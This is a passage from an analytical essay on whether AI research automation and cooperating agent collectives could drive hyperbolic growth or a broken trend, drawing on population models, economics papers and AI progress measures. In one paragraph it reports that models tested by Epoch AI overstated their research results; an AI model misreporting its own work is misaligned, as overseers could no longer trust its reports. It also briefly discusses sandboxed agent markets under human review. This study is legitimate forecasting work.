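Humanity has already grown in this way. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. Animals that compete for food usually multiply more slowly as they become more crowded. But the three researchers argued that people, because they can communicate, can form coalitions until the whole population acts like a single player in a game against nature. A larger population would then be a more effective coalition and grow faster. This argument is very close to the group claim, but it is about people instead of agents.

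Their formula for the population N in year t is

N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

The best fit had K at 179 billion, k at 0.99 and t₀ at 13 November 2026, when the formula gives an infinite population. With these values, growth follows the reinvestment equation with γ = 1 + 1/k, or about 2. For late 1926, a hundred years before t₀, the formula gives 1.9 billion people, which is about right.

The curve held up surprisingly well for a while. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that in 1994, halfway to the date, the population was slightly larger than predicted. It fell below the curve around 2000, according to *End of the world in 2026?*. On the date itself, last month, there were a little over eight billion people.

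Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, supplied an economic explanation for the curve. His simplest model has two parts. For most of history, better technology led to more people rather than richer ones, so population rose until each person was back at a basic income. Each person also has the same chance of inventing something, and everybody can use an invention at no extra cost. Twice as many people therefore make technology grow twice as fast. Together, these assumptions give

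(dp/dt)/p = [g/(1 − α)]·p

where p is population, g is each person's inventiveness and 1 − α is the share of land in production. The growth rate is proportional to the population, so dp/dt is proportional to p², and γ is 2.

In this model, ten times as many people have ten times as many ideas, but nobody becomes more inventive by belonging to a larger group. This is scaling by number, and the only interaction people need is copying. Growth towards infinity therefore doesn't require a collective to gain any new kind of ability.

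Kremer also considered a more general version in which each person's inventiveness can change with population. He estimated from the long historical record and modern growth rates that doubling the number of people multiplies invention by about 2.3. This may be a sign that people invent more in larger groups, as we would expect from von Foerster's coalition, but the estimate depends heavily on the figures Kremer assumed for modern economies.

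The historical data fit the basic prediction. Population grew by less than 0.001% a year before 10,000 BC, by about 0.04% a year from then until the year 1, and by about 0.07% a year from then until 1600. Over the full record, the annual growth rate was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people. Estimates of ancient populations are rough, but Kremer found a similar pattern in three other sets of estimates and when he left out everything before 200 BC.

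A natural experiment gives separate evidence. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut several regions off from one another for about ten thousand years. If more people produce more ideas, larger regions should have advanced faster.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
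| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 0.001 | 0 |

Kremer ranks the regions' technology in the same order as their land area. The Tasmanians lost the ability to make bone tools, and the people of Flinders Island died out. The chance that four inhabited regions would fall into this order at random is 1 in 24. This match is suggestive, but the regions also differed in soil, climate and the plants and animals people could domesticate. Kremer's model also predicts far too few people in the Americas.

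Population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s, then slowed even though people hadn't run out of food or ideas. In Kremer's account, technology eventually improved so fast that births could not keep up, so incomes rose, and parents with higher incomes had fewer children. Invention continued, but the number of inventors no longer grew in proportion to its benefits. An AI collective wouldn't choose to have fewer children, but its owners could break the loop at the same step by taking the profits instead of buying more computers.

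### Three loops in AI

Genewein and colleagues distinguish three ways AI could repeatedly improve itself, and compare each with a way human abilities have grown.

| Loop | What improves | Human counterpart | Requires a collective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Code, training methods and chips | Genetic evolution | No |
| Data | Proofs, tools, notes and other reusable work | Culture | No |
| Cooperation | Division of labour and use of resources | Division of labour | Yes |

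In the design loop, AI improves the design of the next AI. People can't rewrite their own genes so readily, so this loop could matter much more for AI than genetic change has mattered in recent human history. In the data loop, AI systems produce work that saves effort later. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program for chess and Go, improved this way without changing its basic design. It learned from games against itself, and as it got better, it produced better games to learn from.

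The cooperative loop starts when agents divide up work and so use fewer resources for the same result. The collective uses the savings to add more agents. A larger collective can support narrower specialists, just as a city can support a shop that sells only violins, and these specialists save resources again. The loop compounds because the collective reinvests what it saves. Genewein and colleagues distinguish this from adding agents on a fixed budget, where a larger group only has more trouble coordinating.

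If a collective saves 20% of its computing costs by specialising, it can run 25% more agents for the same money. If every further round also saved 20%, the collective would triple in five rounds and keep growing exponentially. If each round saved only half as much as the one before, the collective would level off at about 54% above its original size. To grow faster than exponentially, it would need each round to save more than the last or take less time.

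Today's AI collectives rarely gain from real specialisation, so they provide little evidence for the stronger possibilities. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether this feedback loop will play a major or minor part.

They also point out that people call the result of any rapid take-off a "singularity", although only hyperbolic growth leads to an actual singularity. Strictly speaking, some other curves also reach infinity at a finite date, as Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. But doubly exponential growth, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially, never does.

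### Automating AI research

Economists have worked out the design loop in most detail. A common starting point is the equation

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1 − β)

where A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work it does with a given amount of computing power, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is the productivity of that labour. The exponent λ is the "stepping on toes" parameter from the discussion of swarms, which is lower when researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

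If AI systems do all the research, the amount of labour is the available computing power, C, multiplied by the software's efficiency, so L = C·A. Putting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1 + λ − β)

If computing power is held constant, this becomes the reinvestment equation with γ equal to 1 + λ − β, so efficiency runs away if λ is greater than β. Ord estimated that λ is between about 0.5 and 0.7 for swarms of agents. If λ is 0.6, a β of 0.4 gives a γ of 1.2, and a β of 0.8 gives a γ of 0.8.

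This formula provides the best argument that coordination could lead to a singularity. Suppose that β is 0.8 and that engineers learn to organise agents so well that λ rises from 0.6 to 0.9. Then γ rises from 0.8 to 1.1, and growth runs away instead of slowing down. If better organisation only made every agent twice as productive, it would raise δ but not γ. Proponents of the group claim would therefore need to show that good organisation keeps large groups from wasting effort, not just that it helps a group of a given size.

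Kremer's estimate for people corresponds to a λ of about 1.2, twice what Ord found for agents. The two figures needn't conflict, because Ord's agents all worked on one question at the same time, while Kremer's people worked on many problems over thousands of years. A collective spread over many problems might also waste less effort.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by the research organisation Forethought, estimates whether AI research meets the condition. When software efficiency grows at a steady rate, the equation implies that λ times the growth rate of research labour equals β times the growth rate of efficiency, so efficiency grows faster than labour exactly when λ is greater than β. The paper finds that AI software has probably improved faster than the number of researchers has grown, which would put γ above 1.

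The comparison's weak point is that researchers have also had rapidly growing computing power for their experiments. If some of the past progress came from larger experiments, the comparison overstates labour's contribution, and AI researchers with a fixed stock of computers would make slower progress than it suggests.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to several fields of research that help one another. Better software speeds up chip design, for example, and better chips speed up software research. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

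Fields of research can produce runaway growth together even if none of them could alone. In a simplified case, each of two fields grows in proportion to its own level raised to the power 0.7, times the other's level raised to the power 0.4. If one field stands still, γ for the other is 0.7 and its growth slows down. If both advance together, γ is 1.1 and their growth runs away. The runaway growth is then a property of the whole system that neither field has alone. But the parts of this system are fields, not AI systems, and a single AI model could in principle work in all of them.

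In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues assume full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere, and find a singularity within six years. Little automation outside software is enough in this model, but the simulation does not predict that the assumed automation will happen.

Ord cautions that a model like this describes an explosion of efficiency or labour, not of intelligence. If the same software can run on less computing power, a company gets more researchers, but they may be no cleverer than before. Trammell and Korinek, two economists who reviewed work on the automation of all labour, write that economic growth would rise greatly if machines could produce more machines, but might not if only research were automated. A large rise in growth across the whole economy may therefore require both the loop that makes more members and the one that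 makes better ones.

### The time each round takes

All these equations treat growth as continuous, as if every improvement helped immediately. Real improvements come in rounds, because somebody has to train a model or build a chip before anyone can use it. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time and shows that it matters more than the size of the improvement.

Each round of reinvestment adds a finite amount. If every round takes at least some minimum time, even a second, only finitely many rounds can happen before any given date, so the total is still finite. For example, if the collective with γ = 1.2 can reinvest only once every six months, it is about 2,400 times its original size in year ten, not infinite. It keeps growing faster than exponentially but never reaches a singularity.

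To reach infinity, the collective has to complete infinitely many rounds in a finite time, as in Chalmers's example, where each round takes half as long as the one before. Rounds that last 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼ of a year, and so on, also get shorter, but their total length grows without limit, so they never produce a singularity. If the rounds shorten fast enough, each one needs to add only a fixed improvement.

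The cooperative loop has the advantage of speed. Ord estimates that a round of improvement can take decades for the machines that make chips, months for the main training of a model, and seconds for the scaffold around it. Reorganising a collective mostly means changing the scaffold. But Ord expects these quick loops to run out of improvements soon if the model itself stays the same. A collective that reorganised itself every minute would probably find its best arrangement within days, and would then have to wait months for a better model.

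Ord considers it highly unlikely that anyone could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. He describes a more plausible course in which progress is exponential at first, then speeds up as AI takes over research and generations get shorter. Once generations can't get any shorter, progress is exponential again, at a much higher rate, until some limit in hardware, data or methods makes it level off. There would be no singularity in the strict sense at any stage, although the middle years could be extremely disruptive.

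It would also be hard to recognise a singularity in advance. If monthly growth rates went from 10% to 20% to 30% and kept rising by ten percentage points a month, growth would stay finite on every date, even though those first months look like the start of a singularity. The choice of measure can also mislead. The average time between an AI system's mistakes could reach infinity on a definite day just because its accuracy on the tasks being measured had reached 100%.

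### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, accepts for the sake of argument that machines may come close to human intelligence, and disputes only that growth would then be as fast as the hypothesis claims. In one of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad thinks such extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and that physical possibility isn't enough.

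*Rebooting the singularity*, which Davidson co-wrote, replies to recent sceptics with philosophical and empirical arguments for taking the idea more seriously. Human population growth also accelerated for thousands of years, which makes accelerating growth less extraordinary than it sounds. But Thorstad cites the same record to show that such growth can flatten out, and he is clearly right about that. Defenders have to show that γ would stay above 1 while AI improved by many orders of magnitude.

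Thorstad's next objection is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Research on computer chips became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving at the same rate only because companies put in 18 times as much effort.

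Genewein and colleagues reply that a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers within weeks, or even hours, whereas training people takes years. This is true, but the increase would happen only once, and ideas would keep getting harder to find afterwards. The chip figures provide a stronger reply. If chip capacity doubled every two years, it doubled about 21 times in that period, while research effort doubled just over four times. Each doubling of effort therefore came with about five doublings of capacity. If the researchers had been programs running on the chips, each doubling of capacity would have doubled their number, which is far more growth than was needed to keep up the pace.

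The comparison leaves out the factories, which also became more expensive and which programs can't build by thinking. Still, it shows that ideas can become much harder to find without stopping a runaway loop. The outcome depends on whether AI researchers multiply faster than the difficulty of finding ideas increases.

A third objection is that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and several other fields, according to a *Summary* of Thorstad's paper. The number of transistors on a chip grew 33-million-fold in 50 years, yet few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

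Ord replies that "linear" depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so when a player's rating rises linearly, the odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Switching between such scales does not affect whether a quantity reaches infinity at a finite date. But a version of Thorstad's point still holds, because the loop depends on how much better AI gets at AI research, which chess ratings don't measure.

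Chalmers argued that small differences in the ability to design things lead to large differences in what people design. For instance, an average person could not have done Alan Turing's work. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*, Thorstad answers that this argument confuses intelligence with the ability to design. A slightly more intelligent AI system might be much better at designing AI or hardly better at all, and we can find out which only by measuring AI research.

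Thorstad also points to bottlenecks and physical limits. If 10% of the work in AI research can't go faster, perhaps because experiments take a fixed time, even infinitely fast researchers could speed up the whole process only tenfold. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. Their answer works for tasks that people now do slowly, but not for an experiment that takes a month no matter who runs it.

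### Is the loop running?

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that AI now writes most of the code inside the companies that develop it. Writing code is only part of research, so this doesn't show that progress has already sped up. But the paper predicts that AI will automate most AI research, and perhaps all of it, within a few years, and it cites preliminary evidence that years of progress could then take place within months.

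Google DeepMind looked for such an effect in its own work and found no significant speed-up, Decrypt reports in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). The lab's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. DeepMind attributed the unusually good results of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and investment in the organisation.

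A few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, gave a different impression when he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, as The News International reports in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). An executive's remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a measurement, but both could be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, a lab may need more and more help from AI just to keep progress steady. In the equation for AI research, the loop would then exist, but γ wouldn't be above 1.

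The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more confident that the loop has started. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that AI is already speeding up one lab's research. Mainly for this reason, the group expects AI to be able to replace the best human researchers in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. However, a speed-up at one moment is compatible with any value of γ. If AI doubled the speed of research and the speed then stayed there, the gain would be one-off. Evidence of a runaway loop would be a speed-up that kept growing because of the improvements it had produced.

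Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) tested the step that probably matters most, inventing a new way to train models. It tested whether two models could match a recent human invention they had not seen, and spent thousands of dollars on their experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results, which is a serious weakness in a loop without people because each round would build on claims from the round before. Newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weak evidence that they could have invented it.

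None of the evidence from Epoch AI, DeepMind or the AI Futures Project measures the cooperative loop. Epoch AI tested what individual models can do. The other evidence covers whole laboratories, where people and many AI systems work together, but it doesn't separate the benefit of better coordination from the benefit of better models.

A team of nine agents improved a program for training a small language model. This comes closer to what such a measurement would need, but the improved model was never used as one of the agents.

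## Has the trend been broken?

If a feedback loop were running away, or if groups of agents had gained a powerful new ability, measures of AI progress should eventually depart from their earlier trend. The third premise of the group claim requires such a break. To test it fairly, researchers have to decide beforehand how large a jump counts as a break, because almost any new record can look like one to someone who expects it.

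### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what the past trend predicted, and measures it by how many years early the progress came. This test works for any technology with a record of past progress. Suppose a quantity stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. If it now stands at 800, it has gained 200 units in five years, which would have taken 100 years at the old rate. The discontinuity is therefore 95 years.

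AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything longer large. It examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to cotton ginning. Twenty had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 had at least one of a hundred years or more. The researchers chose areas where they expected to find jumps, so these shares are probably too high for technology in general. Some of the jumps also rest on patchy data. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) counts only ten events that clearly and abruptly moved some measure by more than a century.

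Nuclear weapons are one of the largest examples of a broken trend. The energy they released per unit of weight was about 7,000 years ahead of the earlier trend in explosives. But AI Impacts found no clear sign that they gave more explosive power for the money.

The size of a jump also depends on the curve fitted to past data. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship size had been growing exponentially. A hyperbolic curve fits the growth of the Royal Navy's largest ships without any jump of ten years, and on that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead. This matters for a singularity in the mathematical sense because someone who expects hyperbolic growth will see no break in data that follow it.

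The test can miss developments that redirect a field or take machines past human ability, because these can happen without a discontinuity in the main measure of performance. The neural network AlexNet won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and led much of the field to change its methods, yet its error rate was less than ten years ahead of the trend from the previous two years. Between 1984 and 2018, chess programs went from beating good amateurs to beating everyone, but their ratings never jumped ten years ahead of the trend.

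Progress can also speed up without a jump. After the invention of the printing press, the doubling time of European book production fell from 104 years to 43. At those rates, output would have been only about 10% above the old trend after ten years, but more than two and a half times as high as the old trend after a century. For AI, one should therefore check for both a jump in progress and a change in its growth rate.

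Most of the jumps that AI Impacts found came from new devices, materials and structures, such as the transatlantic telegraph cable. The early Egyptian pyramids, which were more than a thousand years ahead of the trend in building height, may be the closest example of a jump caused by organisation, since they needed a large workforce as well as stone. So there is little historical evidence on how often organising the same workers in a new way produces a jump.

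### How a smooth change can look sudden

Suppose a task has 30 steps and one mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the task 4% of the time, because 0.90³⁰ is about 0.04. If its success rate per step rises to 99%, it finishes the task 74% of the time. Someone who tests only the finished task sees an agent that nearly always fails become one that usually succeeds, although its success rate per step rose by only nine percentage points.

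The table shows what happens if an agent's failure rate per step halves every year.

| Year | Failures per step | Tasks finished |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.00002% |
| 2 | 20% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 10% | 4% |
| 4 | 5% | 21% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 47% |
| 6 | 1.25% | 69% |

For two years the agent seems to make no progress, and then in three years it goes from finishing almost no tasks to finishing nearly half. An index that gained a fixed number of points each time the failure rate per step halved would rise in a straight line throughout. If tasks take 300 steps instead of 30, the same surge comes later, as the failure rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%.

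The surge is still real for anyone who needs finished work. An employer can't use an agent that completes 29 steps of a 30-step job and fails the last one. But a forecaster who had measured performance on each step could have predicted the surge.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

AI researchers have already argued about this problem for single models. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities" that small language models lacked and larger ones seemed to gain abruptly. They plotted accuracy against model size for several families of models, including GPT-3 and PaLM. On tasks such as arithmetic and translation, accuracy stayed flat and then rose steeply as the models got larger, so the results of small models could not be used to predict those of large ones. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) reviews the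 dispute that followed.

A year later, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that many of these jumps came from the way researchers had scored the tests. If a sum has a five-digit answer and a model gets each digit right half the time, it gets the whole answer right 3% of the time. At 90% per digit, that rises to 59%. When the three researchers replaced all-or-nothing scoring with partial credit, most of the curves became smooth. They accepted that some jumps might be genuine.

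Work on small models suggests that some changes in ability are abrupt. Hong and Hong trained a model with 3.6 million parameters, tiny by current standards, to continue Shakespeare's text one character at a time. At one point early in training, its output changed from random fragments to coherent words. Several statistical measures shifted at the same time, but the standard measure of error showed nothing unusual.

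This is only modest evidence against Schaeffer's explanation. A word is correct only if all its letters are, so a count of correct words can surge for the same reason as a count of correct sums. Hong and Hong tried to avoid this by using measures without a threshold, but those measures also describe the words. The experiment also follows one model through its training, whereas Wei and colleagues compared models of different sizes.

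The better evidence is an effect called grokking, which Hong and Hong also describe. Small networks learning a kind of clock arithmetic first memorised their examples and did no better than chance on new ones. After much more training, they suddenly began to get the new ones right. Physicists later used theory to derive such a change in a simple network. It was a discontinuous phase transition, in which a solution that generalises replaces one that memorises. A sudden improvement can therefore be genuine or a product of the scoring, and a graph of the scores alone doesn't show which.

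The same goes for collectives. When stubborn agents tipped a group from one opinion to the other, the change itself was abrupt. The surge in unanimous groups, however, came from an all-or-nothing measure, since the average opinion changed without a jump. If a collective starts to finish month-long projects that it couldn't finish last year, researchers should check how reliably its members complete each step and pass on their work. If that reliability has been rising steadily, the trend hasn't broken.

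Still, organisation could also cause a surge, as in the example of the better orchestrator. Suppose a second agent reviews the work of the agent that gets each of 30 steps right 90% of the time. If the reviewer catches nine mistakes in ten and the first agent corrects them, the pair finishes 74% of tasks instead of 4%, although neither model has improved. If the reviewer is a copy of the first agent that tends to miss the same mistakes, and so catches only half of them, the pair finishes 21%.

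### Two measures of AI progress

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale. The best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra's previous record of 169. Five points is about four months of progress at the earlier rate. The jump above the trend is smaller than that, because some of the gain was expected in the time between the two records.

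The new model would have had to gain about 140 points at once to pass the ten-year threshold. That is more than four times what the best score had gained since September 2024, so the threshold is very high for a field with so short a record. Even a two-year jump, or 28 points, would be extraordinary in AI, and the new model's gain was far smaller.

The record put Fable 5.2 ahead of the trend, so the slope may have become steeper. Suppose it had doubled to 28 points a year, with a new record every three months. Each record would add seven points, which is six months of progress at the old rate. Since that progress would take three months, each record would count as a discontinuity of only three months. No single release would look like a break, even though AI was improving twice as fast as before. One model slightly above the line isn't enough to tell this apart from an ordinary good result,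 but several in a row could be.

Mathematics looks very different. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), an analysis from early December, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved within six months. That was more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the most in any earlier year was four.

The equivalent years of progress depend on the earlier rate used for comparison, which could be the best earlier year or the average since 1992. A third option comes from AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, which found that notable conjectures had a half-life of about 100 years, meaning half would still be open a century after they were proposed. At that rate, mathematicians would need about 56 years to settle 32 of 100 problems.

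| Earlier rate | Progress in six months |
|---|---|
| Best earlier year (4 problems) | 8 years |
| Average from 1992 to 2025 (less than 1 a year) | More than 34 years |
| Half-life of 100 years | About 56 years |

The best earlier year is a poor guide to a trend because it is the luckiest point. On either of the other two, the jump is well over ten years, which makes it at least moderate in AI Impacts' terms. AI Impacts warns that its half-life estimate is probably biased, since people may remember a conjecture because it took so long to prove. But the earlier rate would have to be wrong by a factor of three or more to bring the jump below ten years, so on this measure the trend has broken.

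The index and the count of problems can both be right, because a proof works like the 30-step task. One false step invalidates a long proof, so a steady rise in reliability can produce a sudden rise in finished proofs. The rise was also sudden partly because OpenAI decided to try many problems at once. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 major open problems before publishing results on 372 of them in October. Human mathematicians never had enough time to attempt so many at once, and a weaker model might have solved some of the easier ones months earlier if anyone had tried one on them.

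The count also can't keep growing at this pace for long. At most 68 of the 100 problems remain, which would last about a year at 32 every six months. After that, the measure would fall to zero even if AI were still improving rapidly. New problems will replace the old ones, but it takes time for people to discuss them enough to reach the top 100.

A count also gives every problem the same weight. *Q* (2026), an August note on how much discovery has accelerated, called the rate of solving problems from existing lists a crude metric, though it judged that mathematics had probably sped up. It also reported that the number of software security flaws people found had grown more slowly in the more severe categories. The number of discoveries may therefore rise faster than their importance. This objection applies less to the 32 problems than to most counts, because they come from the top of the list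 and include the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

### Better models or better organisation

Most of what we know about October's results points to better models. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that, according to OpenAI, most of them came from a single prompt to a single agent. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, or very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000. The Navier–Stokes run used at least 6,500 times as many tokens.

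The number of agents alone would also not explain most of the results. Many agents trying one candidate after another can find a counterexample, a single case that disproves a general statement, and a checker can confirm it quickly. But only 21% of the 372 results were counterexamples. Similarly, djbinder found that about a fifth of AI results among the top 300 problems were counterexamples, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

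The batch is little more than the sum of the agents' separate results, because each agent worked on its own problem. One exception is a new proof that settles Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions by showing that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain type, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof relies on two other results from the batch. Four papers in the batch also cite its most famous result, which shows that the points that the Riemann hypothesis concerns lie in a narrower strip than anyone had proved before. In these cases the agents built on one another's work, as mathematicians do, but a single agent that kept its results and worked through the problems in turn could have done the same more slowly.

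The strip result is also the main exception to the single-agent procedure. OpenAI said it was produced differently, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than three hours of computing. About six weeks later, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the full Riemann hypothesis together with internal Claude models. Perhaps single agents are now enough for most open problems and the hardest still need a larger or better-organised effort. But the hardest problems also get the best models, the most computing power and the most expert attention, so we can't tell from these cases which of these made the difference.

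An experiment could separate the effect of the model from that of the organisation by holding the model fixed and varying the organisation, then doing the reverse. Companies keep their old models and the software around them, so they could run last year's model with this year's organisation, which nobody can do with ancient societies and the invention of writing. All four combinations of old and new model and organisation would get the same problems, tools and number of tokens. The figures below are invented to show how to read the result.

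| | Last year's organisation | This year's organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's model | 10% solved | 15% solved |
| This year's model | 30% solved | 60% solved |

The success rate has risen by 50 percentage points. The better model alone accounts for 20 of them and the better organisation alone for 5. The remaining 25 appear only when the two are combined, so they can't be credited to either one separately. A result like this would support the group claim quite well, because it would mean better models gain more from working together.

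Like the proposed comparison on the Euler problem, this comparison would need repeated runs on problems that the models had never seen solved. The organisations compared should include a single agent with good notes and a group of agents that never communicate.

Researchers would have to compare the best collective with the best single agent in each new generation of models to find a break in the trend. If the group claim is right, the collective's lead will grow, perhaps suddenly. The closest evidence so far is a comparison by Kim and colleagues, in which teams helped less as single agents got better. The study tested small teams on standard benchmarks, and the lead might still grow on problems that no single agent can solve.

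### How one would recognise patchwork AGI

The Capabilities Index compares models, so it could miss a general intelligence that first appeared in a network of agents. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for networks that routinely solve tasks none of their members can solve alone, across enough fields to count as general intelligence. They propose to monitor three things:

- how complex a task the most capable groups of agents can complete
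- how often new combinations of agents produce abilities of a new kind
- whether parts of the network settle into stable clusters that exchange a great deal of information, which they call "intelligence cores"

The clusters would be the easiest to observe, for anyone with access to the traffic between agents, but they are weak evidence of intelligence. A bank's payment agents might exchange millions of messages a day with the same few partners only to settle accounts. Stable clusters would be stronger evidence if they appeared as the network became more capable.

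Completing harder tasks is better evidence of a network's general intelligence, provided that the best single agent also attempts them with the same tools and budget. Researchers would have to repeat that comparison with every new model, because a network that performs as well as before might no longer count as generally intelligent if a newer single agent can match it.

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that patchwork AGI "may lack a clear moment of arrival", since skills may accumulate gradually. They therefore recommend tracking how fast the abilities of groups grow as well as watching for a particular level. Economic figures could even be misleading at first, making a network that is approaching general intelligence look like a poor investment. When companies adopted electricity and computers, they had to reorganise before they saw much benefit, and measured productivity can fall during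 that period.

### Whether a singularity could go unnoticed

A transition can go unnoticed because it is gradual or because nobody is measuring the right thing, and these have different consequences for the group claim. Latin turned into French over centuries, and no single day marked the change, although a Roman would not have understood French. If patchwork AGI arrived that gradually, the world could end up very different without the trend having been broken, because each year's progress would have been close to what one would have predicted from previous years.

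A jump could go unnoticed if nobody is measuring. Someone might introduce a much better orchestrator into a large network, and the network's abilities might leap in a week while companies and governments kept testing models one at a time. This would still be a real discontinuity, and investigators could later date it from the logs.

A runaway loop could likewise begin unnoticed, since hyperbolic and exponential growth look almost the same in their first years. People would soon see its effects, even if they misjudged the cause. Genewein and colleagues doubt that "singularity", which suggests a point that one passes, is the right picture. They think AI progress might keep accelerating and could be better described as a series of large changes across science and technology. People might then notice every change and still disagree about whether a singularity had taken place.

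### How fast institutions can change

AI could break its own trend and still change society slowly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the speed of human and organisational change will limit the effects of AI more than its capabilities will. They take the automation of AI research seriously and expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They call AI transformative but object to the idea that a superintelligence would simply overcome every obstacle.

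Kapoor and colleagues' main example is medicine. AI may well find promising drugs much faster, but a drug still has to pass clinical trials, which take years because of regulation and the risk to patients. If a drug took three years to discover and seven to test, instant discovery would shorten the ten years to seven. Kapoor and colleagues don't treat such delays as fixed. They want people to ask how to speed up drug testing, for instance by doing more of it in computer simulations, and they think institutions need serious reform.

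The argument builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They counted even electricity and the internet as "normal", so the term allows for enormous change. It mainly excludes the view that AI is something like a separate species whose arrival makes ordinary institutions irrelevant.

Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. The mathematical record is therefore a poor guide to the economy, because mathematics is about the most verifiable subject there is. A computer can check many of the new proofs line by line, but no program can check in the same way whether a hospital should merge with its neighbour.

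One reply is that collectives of agents may take over some of the work of institutions. Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to form groups like companies, including fully automated firms. They point out that agents can exchange information very quickly, and that one coordinator could deal directly with every member, removing layers of management. A new firm of agents wouldn't have to persuade an old firm to reform, because it could compete for the old firm's customers. Imas, Koh and Legg argue that coordination is what holds back the economic effects of AI. If they are right, agents that were good at coordinating would remove the bottleneck on which Kapoor and colleagues rely.

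This reply works well for institutional delay that consists of paperwork. Agents could prepare a drug company's application, check it against the rules and answer the regulator's questions in hours. They could also help the regulator read the application. They couldn't find out any sooner whether a drug causes harm after five years, unless a simulation became good enough to replace the patients. Agents also can't give themselves the authority to approve the drug, which a legislature has to grant. People who distrust a decision by machines can refuse to accept it, however quickly it comes.

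The share of the delay in each category varies by institution, and nobody seems to have measured it. A tax office might change within a few years and a constitution hardly at all. Sudden change is most likely where agents can already do most of the work and the cost of connecting them is the main obstacle. Tomašev and colleagues warn that once this obstacle is gone, agents could spread faster than people build safeguards.

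Their own proposal would deliberately slow the agents down. They want markets of agents to run in controlled environments, apart from the open internet and the real financial system, with people verifying what the agents do before it affects the outside world. Even a very capable collective could then affect the outside world no faster than people could review its actions, unless those in charge dropped the reviews.
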